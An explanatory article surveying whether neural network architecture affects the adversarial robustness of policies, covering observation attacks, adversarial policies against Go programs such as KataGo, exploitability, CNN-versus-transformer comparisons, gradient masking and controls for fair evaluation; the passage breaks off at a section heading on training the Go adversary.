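# Whether network architecture affects the adversarial robustness of neural policies

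## What are a policy's architecture and its worst-case robustness?

A neural policy is a neural network that chooses an agent's actions. It takes in what the agent observes, such as a Go position, a video-game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a policy is written as a function π from observations to probability distributions over actions. Neural policies have beaten professional Go players and learned to control robots, but attackers can deliberately make them fail. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a policy continues to perform well under attack.

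A network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has, how many there are, how wide they are and how they connect. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) states that the right architecture can significantly improve a policy's resilience. Testing such a claim requires separating the effect of architecture from everything else that shapes a policy's behaviour, and measuring how badly the policy can be made to fail.

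### Architecture, data, training and search

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the two network outputs that KataGo, for years the strongest publicly available Go program, uses in play. A policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Several other heads, including one that predicts the opponent's next move, are used only to speed up training. The layers that feed these heads are the architecture. One much-studied KataGo network has 40 blocks of layers and computes 256 numbers for every point of the board.

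The program trains by self-play, using positions from games against itself. It adjusts its policy head to imitate the outcome of a tree search and its value head to predict who won. It also searches during play, exploring possible continuations before each move and using the network to propose moves and judge the resulting positions. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

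Search and training method can each change a policy's behaviour without any change to its architecture. Wang and colleagues estimate that a KataGo network without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The same network using 4,096 visits of search is much stronger than the best humans. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained one architecture on four Atari games with three learning algorithms. All the policies were vulnerable to attack, but those trained with deep Q-learning were the most vulnerable. So when two policies with different architectures differ in robustness, the architecture may not be the cause.

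Training data are harder to separate from architecture, because a reinforcement learner gathers its own examples by acting, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed collection of pictures. Huang and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm, and even the random starting weights, affect which situations the agent meets in training. Architecture must affect them too. Two networks with different architectures, trained by self-play under identical rules, will play different games and so learn from different positions. An experimenter can fix the procedure that produces the data, but can fix the data themselves only by training both networks on the same recorded games.

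### How layers pass information

The usual reason for expecting architecture to affect robustness is inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define it as whatever lets a learning algorithm prefer one solution to another independently of the data it has seen. Many functions would fit the same training games equally well but differ outside those games, which is where an attacker looks for weaknesses.

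A Go board can be represented as a grid of 361 points, each with a short list of numbers. A convolutional layer updates every point by combining its numbers with those of its near neighbours, often in a three-by-three window, and it uses the same weights everywhere on the board. Battaglia and colleagues call the two resulting biases locality, because only neighbours interact within a layer, and translation invariance, because a rule learned in one corner applies everywhere else. According to *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), a paper on such biases in reinforcement learning, locality suits most environments whose grids depict physical space, because things close together are more likely to affect each other. But locality also makes information travel slowly. With three-by-three windows it moves one point per layer, so a stack of only these layers needs 18 of them to connect opposite edges of the board.

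A self-attention layer, the core of a transformer, has no such limit. A vision transformer turns the image or board into tokens, each a vector that stands for one patch or point. The layer computes a score for each pair of tokens based on their contents. It converts each token's scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to give that token a weighted average of the contents of all tokens. A single layer can therefore link opposite corners. *Grid-to-Graph* treats self-attention as a fully connected graph, for which computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, whereas computation for convolution grows in proportion to that number. With one token per point, a Go board gives each layer 130,321 pairs to score.

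The bias is correspondingly weak. Battaglia and colleagues describe the ordinary fully connected layer, in which every input can influence every output, as having hardly any relational bias. Self-attention is more structured, since it applies the same scoring rule to all pairs and computes new weights for each new input. But it doesn't favour nearby pairs over distant ones, so the network has to learn from its data where neighbours matter.

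Recurrent layers process inputs over time by keeping a hidden state, a vector that serves as memory. At each step they map the previous hidden state and the current input to a new hidden state. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the layer reuses the same mapping at every step, which biases it towards rules that hold at any time step. The Atari policies of Huang and colleagues had no recurrent layers. They received the last four frames stacked together and had no memory of earlier ones.

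These tendencies don't limit what a network can represent. A deep convolutional network can learn to relate distant stones, and a transformer can learn to attend to neighbours. Battaglia and colleagues also list data augmentation, penalties on large weights and the choice of optimiser as sources of bias, and they warn that a bias which does not fit the problem can hurt performance. In Go, for example, KataGo's developer suspected that convolution leads programs to a local rule for judging groups of stones, which breaks down on large groups.

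### Two threat models

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the attacker knows. Research on neural policies mostly uses two.

In an observation attack, the attacker alters the input on its way to the policy. The world stays as it was; only the victim's perception of it changes. If *x* is the true observation, the attacker looks for an altered observation *x′* that solves

maximise D( π(·|*x*), π(·|*x′*) ) subject to ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε,

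where D measures how far the victim's action probabilities have moved and ε is the attacker's budget. Under the most common way of measuring distance, the constraint means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, computes for each pixel the direction in which a change does most harm and shifts every pixel by ε in that direction. Huang and colleagues found that a budget of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, often cut an Atari policy's score by half or more. That is so small a change that it disappears when one stores the frame as an ordinary 8-bit image.

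Random noise degrades a policy's performance far less than adversarial perturbations of similar size. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found adversarial perturbations an order of magnitude more effective than random noise. A policy that performs well with a noisy camera may therefore still be easy to attack.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the other threat model because attackers can seldom edit someone else's camera feed. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot alter the images its camera records. In this model, the attacker controls an opponent in a shared environment and can take only the actions open to any opponent. The victim's policy is fixed, as deployed policies often are, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and find an attack by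 solving an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Their clearest case is a game between two simulated humanoids, in which a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker, after less than 3% as much training as the victim had received, never stood up at all. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and won 86%. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a "mask", replacing its view of the opponent with a constant. The masked runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw and hardly at all through physical interference. Nor was the problem mere unfamiliarity, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of these games. (The mask is no cure. Against a normal blocker the masked runner lost 78% of games.)

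An observation attack exploits large changes in a network's output caused by small changes in its input. An adversarial policy creates real situations that the victim misjudges, and these may look nothing like the situations in training. An architecture that limits how much small input changes affect the output has an obvious use against observation attacks, but it is not obvious how it would help against a fallen opponent or a strange but legal Go position.

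Attackers also differ in what they know. With white-box access, they have the victim's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through the network. With gray-box access, as Wang and colleagues define it, they can run the victim's network on any input and read the output but cannot see the weights, like someone attacking a commercial Go program on their own computer. With black-box access, they see at most the victim's actions. Huang and colleagues studied attackers who could not query the victim at all. These attackers trained their own policy in the same environment, designed perturbations against it, and hoped the perturbations would also work on the victim. Some knew the victim's training algorithm and architecture, while others did not know the algorithm. Attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the weakest did substantial damage. Schott and colleagues,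 however, have no gray-box category and class attackers who can query action probabilities as black-box.

### Exploitability

For a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory supplies an exact measure of worst-case performance. Let *v*₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected payoff, and let *v*₁* be the value of the game, which is what player 1 can guarantee by playing perfectly. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a policy π₁ as

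δ₁(π₁) = *v*₁* − min over π₂ of *v*₁(π₁, π₂).

The opponent that attains the minimum is the best response to π₁. For a pair of policies, one for each seat, exploitability is the average of the two shortfalls. It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by deviating alone.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, and that a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a fifth, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a round. Always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and always playing rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. No mix of the three moves does better than always playing paper. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.3.

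Suppose the attacker tries only rock, loses 0.1 a round, and wrongly concludes that the policy has no weakness. Exploitability is defined by the best possible opponent, so any particular attack can only give a lower bound on it. A better attacker, such as one who retrains against the policy under test, may raise that bound but can't lower the true exploitability.

In small games, researchers can compute the best response exactly and measure how far real attacks fall short of it. Timbers and colleagues tested two attack methods against very simple players in a simplified two-player poker. Against a player that acts at random, a perfect exploiter wins 8.80 big blinds a game. Their learned attacker won 8.71, and an older hand-built method won only 5.69. Against a player that always calls, the hand-built method did better, winning 2.31 of a possible 2.33, while the learned attacker won 1.61.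 Either method alone would have made one of these players seem more robust than it was.

Learned attacks can also fail. In chess, the same attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not versions with at least twice the training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the attacker never happened to win a first game against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The failure alone doesn't show whether those versions are more robust or this attacker was too weak to get started.

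### Why average strength does not settle the matter

A rating or a win rate averages a policy's results over the opponents it has played, while exploitability measures how it does against the opponent that would beat it most heavily. The average can never be lower than the worst case, but it can be higher by any amount. The rock-heavy policy from the example earns 0.1 a round against opponents who always play rock and 0.2 against those who always play scissors. In a league split evenly between the two, it would average 0.15 and rank above the unexploitable policy, which plays each move a third of the time and would average 0.

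Strong opponents do not solve this problem, because a perfect player tries to avoid losing, not to exploit the other side's mistakes. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable program against a badly flawed one. The first program won only about 30% of what a dedicated exploiter could have won.

Wang and colleagues found a cycle in Go in which their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. Some theorists had expected skill at real games to become more of a simple ranking as players improve, with stronger players beating weaker ones. One might also have hoped that Go policies would be robust, because the game is adversarial and idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium.

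### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones in games such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. No program plays Go perfectly, so each has some losing line, but programs differ in how hard that line is to find and how foolish the mistake is. With these differences in mind, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) offer three definitions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

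A policy has **human robustness** if it does not commit blunders that a person would avoid. It lacks this robustness if an all-knowing observer could hand some of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. KataGo fails this test against the cyclic attack, in which the adversary lures it into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. An amateur who took over in time would capture the adversary's weak stones inside the ring and save the game.

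**Training-compute robustness** is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the policy at a chosen rate, where the adversary uses no more computation per move than the policy does. It can conveniently be given as a share of the computation used to train the policy. One adversary in the study beat a late-2023 KataGo network playing with 512 visits in 91% of games, after training with 6% as much computation as the network had. The network's robustness at that win rate is therefore at most 6%. It may be lower, since an untried attack might need less computation.

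**Inference-compute robustness** is the rate at which a policy's results against an adversary improve as the policy uses more inference compute. The original cyclic adversary won 97% of games against a KataGo network that used 4,096 visits per move. The network still lost 72% of games with ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much search. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing this rate with how fast the program improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program is not good at correcting its own mistakes.

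The definitions can disagree about the same network. The adversary that needed only 6% of its victim's training compute wins by inducing a mistake that no competent human would make, which counts against the victim's robustness under both the human and training-compute definitions. But the adversary is much less effective when the victim searches more deeply, so the victim looks fairly robust against this one opponent under the inference-compute definition.

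## What makes a comparison between architectures fair?

The longest-running dispute about architecture and robustness concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to a category. Early studies found vision transformers clearly more robust than convolutional networks (CNNs), but later work traced much of that lead to differences in training and the choice of attack. The same errors apply to comparisons of policies, although findings about classifiers don't transfer directly, because a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives.

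### The early case for transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compared 20 published networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. One of their attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

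*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇L(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ),

where L is the network's loss on the correct category *y*, α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the budget ε from its original value. They also used AutoAttack, a package of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

Under AutoAttack with a budget of ε = 0.001, a small vision transformer had a robust accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 13.2% for a version of ResNet-50, the most widely used CNN, and 16.7% for the best pure CNN. Shao and colleagues attributed the gap to the kind of detail each network uses. When they kept only the attack's fine, high-frequency patterns, raising the budget from 0.001 to 0.01 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, but a mid-sized transformer's only from 66.3% to 33.4%. Coarse, low-frequency patterns hurt the two about equally. Putting convolutional layers in front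 of the transformer raised its accuracy on clean images from 75.7% to 84.0% but cut its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7%. These results fit the idea that convolution, with its small windows, favours edges and textures that an attacker can easily disturb.

The comparison was loosely controlled, however. The small transformer had about twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 and had trained on 14 million more images. The extra images alone can't explain its lead, because two CNNs trained on even larger collections scored below 9%. The perturbation budget was also tiny, and at ε = 0.01 AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to about zero.

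### Matching size and training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such studies compared large transformers with small CNNs and trained them differently. They instead trained two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) and the transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million), for 100 passes through ImageNet with no extra images. Accuracy on clean images was 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S. Under attacks with ε = 0.001, the transformer still led, but only by 22.1% to 17.8%. At the more usual budget of 4/255, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

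To compare the networks at that larger budget, Bai and colleagues used adversarial training, which attacks the network's training pictures as it learns. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

After this training, the transformer DeiT-S had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and the CNN ResNet-50 had 26.4%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ReLU, the function ResNet-50 normally applies to each unit's output, with GELU, which DeiT-S uses. ReLU sets negative values to zero and so has a sharp corner, while GELU is a smooth curve of similar shape. With GELU, ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 35.51%, about the same as DeiT-S's.

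Bai and colleagues describe this as letting the CNN adopt the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network and stays in place after training. So a small architectural detail added nine percentage points, while the choice between convolution and attention made no measurable difference.

The two networks also used partly different training recipes, because no single recipe suited both. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the transformer's strong data augmentation (random distortion and mixing of training pictures). DeiT-S lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under PGD when trained with the CNN's recipe. Even with its own recipe, it reached only about 4% until Bai and colleagues introduced the augmentation gradually.

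In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues defended the opposite policy of taking each network as its designers tuned it, arguing that a common setting may happen to favour one architecture. This avoids handicapping either network, but it compares architecture, data and tuning effort all at once. A shared recipe isolates the architecture better if it works for both networks, but in this case it did not. The sensible compromise is to tune each architecture with the same effort and also report the shared-recipe result.

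Differences in training alone can produce a large gap in robustness. Bai and colleagues also attacked normally trained versions of DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50 by pasting textured patches over up to a tenth of each picture. Under this attack, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 47.7% and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. They suspected that the gap came from CutMix, an augmentation method that pastes a piece of one training picture into another, because only DeiT-S had been trained with it. When they trained ResNet-50 with CutMix and random distortions, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, and its clean accuracy barely changed.

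Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, widened the comparison to 20 architectures. They gave all of them the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, using attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount. Under that same limit, the CNNs did better. ResNet classified 45.4% of pictures correctly against AutoAttack, while PVTv2, a transformer, classified 38.2% correctly. When the limit instead applied to the sum of all the changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot, ResNet's accuracy was 15.9% and PVTv2's was 46.1%. When a picture counted only if the model classified it correctly under every kind of attack, PVTv2 came first with 33.5%, and ResNet scored 14.3%.

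Liu and colleagues conclude that CNNs overfit to the attack they train on, and that attention helps because it leaves more weights close to zero. The overfitting conclusion fits ResNet and its relatives well, but the explanation based on weights is less convincing. VGG, an old and plain CNN, had fewer near-zero weights than CvT, a transformer with some convolution, yet VGG scored 25.3% in the worst case and CvT scored 8.8%, the lowest of all the networks. The networks also ranged from 0.7 to 56 million parameters, because training collapsed when they were forced to the same size. Their clean accuracy after adversarial training ranged from 63% to 90%.

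### Findings since 2025

These results are now dated, partly because CNNs have changed. ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022, borrows many features of transformer design, including GELU. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found no clear winner between such networks and the best transformers. However, they studied unfamiliar images and the reliability of the networks' confidence, not attacks.

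Convolutional networks did best in the broadest recent comparison of architectures under attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 40 pre-trained networks with two methods of adversarial training and three ways of adapting a network to a new task, on six small image datasets. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each of the 1,440 combinations. They trained against one kind of perturbation and tested on clean images, three kinds of adversarial perturbation, and ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. A convolutional network came first on all six datasets. The best overall was a ConvNeXt, which scored 19.8 out of a possible 30, ahead of a convolution-attention hybrid with 18.7.

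This appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that CNNs perform poorly against attacks they have not trained on. But the two studies used different CNNs, and ConvNeXt was not among the 20 networks Liu and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues also trained from scratch with one set of settings, while the 2025 study started from pre-trained networks and tuned each one. The 2025 result is limited to networks of up to 90 million parameters learning from little data, and the researchers say that attention may do better at larger scale. They also set the tuning budget by total computation, so networks that are slow to train may have had fewer tuning attempts.

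Research from 2026 has not settled whether transformers are more robust than CNNs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that transformers cluster above most CNNs on a measure of how much a network relies on robust features, although EfficientNet, a CNN designed partly by automated search, achieves comparable robustness. By contrast, *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that every adversarial training method it tested did worse on a standard vision transformer. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also calls transformers more fragile in adversarial training, but it relies on a matched comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, so it adds little independent evidence.

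Some recent comparisons still use unequally trained networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares two robust CNNs with two robust transformers and reports that one of the CNNs had a shorter training schedule, a different optimiser and weaker augmentation than the other three networks. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), most studies compare scores without analysing what attention does during adversarial training. At present, if CNNs or transformers do better in one of these settings, that alone is not a good reason to expect them to do better in a new one.

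### Patches can reverse the ranking

A fair comparison depends on the type of attack as much as on the training. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) compares a small DeiT with a ResNet-50 trained with the same settings. The transformer divides each picture into 196 square patches, one per token. When natural corruptions such as noise or blur were applied to 96 of the patches, the transformer misclassified 7.4% of the pictures and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. But when a single patch was replaced with a pattern optimised to cause an error, the transformer misclassified 61.5% and ResNet-50 30.6%.

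They attribute both results to attention. The transformer gives little weight to patches that contain only noise, so ordinary damage does less harm, but an attacker can design a patch that attracts attention. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) shows how this works in an object detector. Each token has a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first attends to the second. The queries tend to lie close together, so a patch that moves its key towards them can draw attention from all of them at once.

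A damaged patch can have a large effect on an attention layer because a single token can receive most of the weight. A token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. If 196 tokens have equal scores, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. Raising one token's score by 8 increases its weight to 94%. In a convolutional network, the influence of a damaged patch has to spread layer by layer.

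*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. The attack first finds the patch that receives the most attention in an early layer of the transformer. It then optimises that patch's pixels to cause a wrong answer and to increase the attention the patch receives. CNNs have no attention scores, so for them the attack picks the patch whose pixels most affect the output. The results for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 depend on how much of the patch the attacker may change, and how strongly.

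| Attack on a single patch | Robust accuracy of DeiT-S | Robust accuracy of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the patch's pixels, any change | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| Whole patch, each pixel by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| Whole patch, each pixel by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Whole patch, any change | 6.3% | 24.0% |

The transformer is more robust when the changes are sparse or faint and less robust when they are dense and strong. Fu and colleagues used published networks that had been trained differently, so this experiment alone can't show that attention causes the difference. Gu and colleagues matched the training, which makes that explanation more plausible. But in their tests, each adversarial patch lined up exactly with one of the transformer's input patches. A digital attacker can arrange this, but a sticker on a real object would rarely line up this way.

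### Why a fixed attack flatters a new architecture

A fixed attack is one made against another system, or an earlier version of the same system, and reused unchanged. It takes little compute and gives every network the same test, but it favours whichever network least resembles the one the attacker started from.

Suppose two networks each score the correct category by a weighted sum of four pixels. Network A has weights (4, 3, 1, −1) and network B has weights (1, −1, 3, 4). An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε designs the attack on A, moving each pixel by ε against the sign of A's weight. This lowers A's score by (4 + 3 + 1 + 1)ε = 9ε. The same perturbation changes B's score by (−1 + 1 − 3 + 4)ε, which raises it by ε. B looks immune, but an attack designed from B's own weights lowers its score by 9ε too. The two networks are equally sensitive, and B appears more robust only because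 it was tested with an attack designed for A.

Real networks differ in a similar way. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that attacks on CNNs work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. An attack computed on a CNN therefore puts much of its perturbation budget into fine detail that has little effect on a transformer. As a result, perturbations designed on CNNs rarely fooled transformers in Shao and colleagues' experiments, while those designed on transformers transferred better to CNNs.

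*The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2023) measured robustness with transferred attacks. Li and colleagues designed attacks on each of six networks, tried them on the other five, and scored each network by how often the others' attacks fooled it. On one image dataset the transformer scored 0.30 and the two CNNs averaged 0.96, where lower is better. They conclude that the transformer offers defenders more robustness in this setting. That may be true against an attacker who can't see or query the transformer and doesn't think to start from a similar one. But their attacks had a budget of 4/255, and Shao and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a transformer of the same design to zero with direct attacks at a smaller budget.

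A new architecture initially looks more robust than it is because attackers have spent years on its predecessor. Their old attacks fail on the new network for reasons that have little to do with how many weaknesses it has. Likewise, if an adversary that learned to beat convolutional Go programs loses to a transformer, that is only weak evidence that the transformer is more robust.

### Gradient masking and how to check for it

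Even an attack on the right network can miss harmful inputs because the network's gradients do not lead to them. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier gives the correct category a probability *p*. The usual loss is −log *p*, and its derivative with respect to the network's raw score for that category is *p* − 1. If *p* is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. A small change to the picture might still flip the answer, and an attacker could find it by using the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Gradients can also be misleading when part of the network is not differentiable or when its output varies at random.

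One defense known to fail is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first to smooth the second network's decisions. Schott and colleagues note that researchers have also applied the method to reinforcement learning, but that distilled networks remain vulnerable to well-designed gradient attacks and to attacks that use no gradients.

A weak attack can reverse a ranking between architectures. In Shao and colleagues' tests with ε = 0.001, Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD, while ResNet-50 kept 28.2%. Under AutoAttack, Swin kept 7.9% and ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. This drop shows that PGD had badly overstated Swin's robustness, but it doesn't prove that Swin masks its gradients, because AutoAttack differs from PGD in several ways. The plain vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 55.4% to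 48.1%.

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* attributes the transformer's poor results to noisy gradients, which point the training attack in the wrong direction. If so, the same noise could also weaken evaluators' attacks and make transformers look more robust than they are.

The most important of evaluators' four standard checks is to redesign or retrain the attack against the network under test, making it an adaptive attack. Patch-Fool, one such attack, shows that adaptation can go wrong. Against a larger DeiT, an attack optimized only to cause wrong answers left 22.1% robust accuracy. When Fu and colleagues added the goal of attracting the network's attention, the two goals interfered and robust accuracy rose to 63.5%. Removing the conflict between the two gradients lowered it to 19.0%. An evaluator who had stopped at the second version would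 have reported a robust network. It is therefore wise to run generic attacks as well, and to count an input as safe only if every attack fails on it.

If the network involves randomness, a gradient computed from one random draw is correct only for that draw, so the attacker should average gradients over many draws. The evaluator also has to repeat each trial, because a single success or failure may be luck.

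Attacks that don't use gradients provide a check on those that do. They try changes to the input, look at the network's outputs and keep the changes that help. Attackers with full access have this information and more, so they should do at least as well. If a gradient-free attack, or one transferred from another network, beats the direct gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading. Shao and colleagues included transferred attacks partly for this reason.

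The last check is to raise the attack budget until success levels off. Against the adversarially trained DeiT-S, Bai and colleagues' PGD attack reduced accuracy to 43.95% after 5 steps, 41.03% after 10, 40.34% after 50 and 40.32% after 100, so more steps would have gained almost nothing. Yet AutoAttack, with the same limit on pixel changes, reduced accuracy to 35.50%, so a plateau under one attack does not rule out further weaknesses in the network. Evaluators should also raise the limit on pixel changes. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn any picture plain grey, so if accuracy does not eventually fall to the level of guessing, the attack is faulty.

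### Controls for a study of policies

A fair comparison of policies starts with equal clean performance. Shao and colleagues' data show why. Using a method that adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a second network, they calculated the share of pictures for which they could guarantee a correct answer despite any change up to a given size. For one such size, the share was 39.7% for a small transformer and 26.8% for ResNet-50. But the transformer was also more accurate with the noise and no attacker, at 64.8% compared with 47.8%. As fractions of those accuracies, the guaranteed shares are 61% and 56%, a much smaller difference.

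Clean performance is harder to match between policies than between classifiers. An experimenter can test two classifiers on the same data, but an agent's score is its total reward over an episode, which in a game depends on its opponent. The experimenter should make sure the agents score similarly against several opponents and report any remaining differences.

Robust accuracy on single inputs carries over worst from classifiers to policies. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions in an episode, any error is fatal, and the attacker causes an error at each step with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The agent survives with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the chance of error is 0.005 instead, it survives 37% of the time. A difference of half a percentage point that hardly anyone would notice in a classifier nearly triples the survival rate. In another task the agent might recover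 from every error, and the same difference would not matter. An altered action also changes what the agent sees next, and may take it into situations it never met in training. A study of policies therefore has to measure reward or wins over whole episodes, as well as how often the attack changes an action.

Equal training can mean the same number of games, the same amount of computation or the same effort spent on tuning, and these conflict when one architecture is slower than another. The best approach is to hold one of them fixed and report the others. For agents that learn from their own play, a second comparison, with the architectures trained on the same recorded games, would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The networks should also be the same size, since size may itself affect robustness.

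Training with several random seeds matters more for agents than for classifiers, because an agent's starting weights also affect its training data. With only one trained policy per architecture, an experimenter can't tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or from chance in a training run. The experimenter should also train the attacker several times, but use the strongest attacker rather than the average one, because robustness concerns the worst case. The experimenter should then test that attacker again on new games, since the best of several scores is partly luck.

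If two game-playing networks use a tree search, which ordinary image classifiers do not, both should get the same number of visits. But one network may take longer to evaluate a position, so a study should report results at equal visits and at equal computing time. Matching the amount of search can also conflict with the first control. Giving the weaker network more visits may equalise playing strength, but then any difference in robustness might come from the extra search. Results with no search and at several levels of search would show whether the ranking of the architectures stays the same.

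Finally, a study should plot attack success against the attacker's computation, because a single win rate doesn't show how much computation the attack took. Attacking a classifier usually takes tens or hundreds of gradient steps per image, whereas training an adversarial policy may take millions of games. The curves for two architectures can also cross, so the one that better resists short attacks may be more vulnerable to long ones. Studies should compare how much training compute an attacker needs to reach a given win rate against each policy (its training-compute robustness) and the point where each policy's curve levels off.

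For adversarial policies, levelling off is weaker evidence than for classifiers. The attacker can only make legal moves, so researchers have no pixel limit they can raise until the attack must succeed. Gradient masking matters less, because the attacker learns from wins and losses rather than from the victim's gradients. But if an attacker never wins a first game, as may have happened in Timbers and colleagues' chess tests, its curve stays flat however weak the victim is. One remedy is to start the attacker from an adversary that already beats a similar policy, or to train it first against weaker versions of the victim, so that it has some wins to learn from.

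## Why were convolutional networks blamed for the defeats of Go programs?

KataGo loses to Wang and colleagues' adversary because it misjudges one rare shape, a large ring of stones. Other leading Go programs misjudged the same shape. All of them used convolutional networks, and KataGo's developer plausibly explained how convolution could lead to the mistake.

### A cyclic attack, move by move

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the open has four liberties, and a pair of touching stones has six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group, removing it from the board. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and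 White gets a few extra points for playing second.

A group lives permanently if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but can't place a stone in either while the other is open. A group without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a living group or by capturing the stones around it. When two such groups fight, the one with more liberties usually captures the other. A program that overcounts a group's liberties may therefore fail to defend it in time.

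Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens so badly that KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. Any strong player would consider this group dead, meaning that Black can capture it whatever White does. Elsewhere, the adversary plays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black.

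From move 74, the adversary, playing White, uses the dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's black stones form a ring around them, and White gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move, which Wang and colleagues think a person who had played for only a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. After White's move 189, nothing can save the ring and Black has lost, though the game goes on for another 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until late in the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

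### How Wang and colleagues trained the adversary

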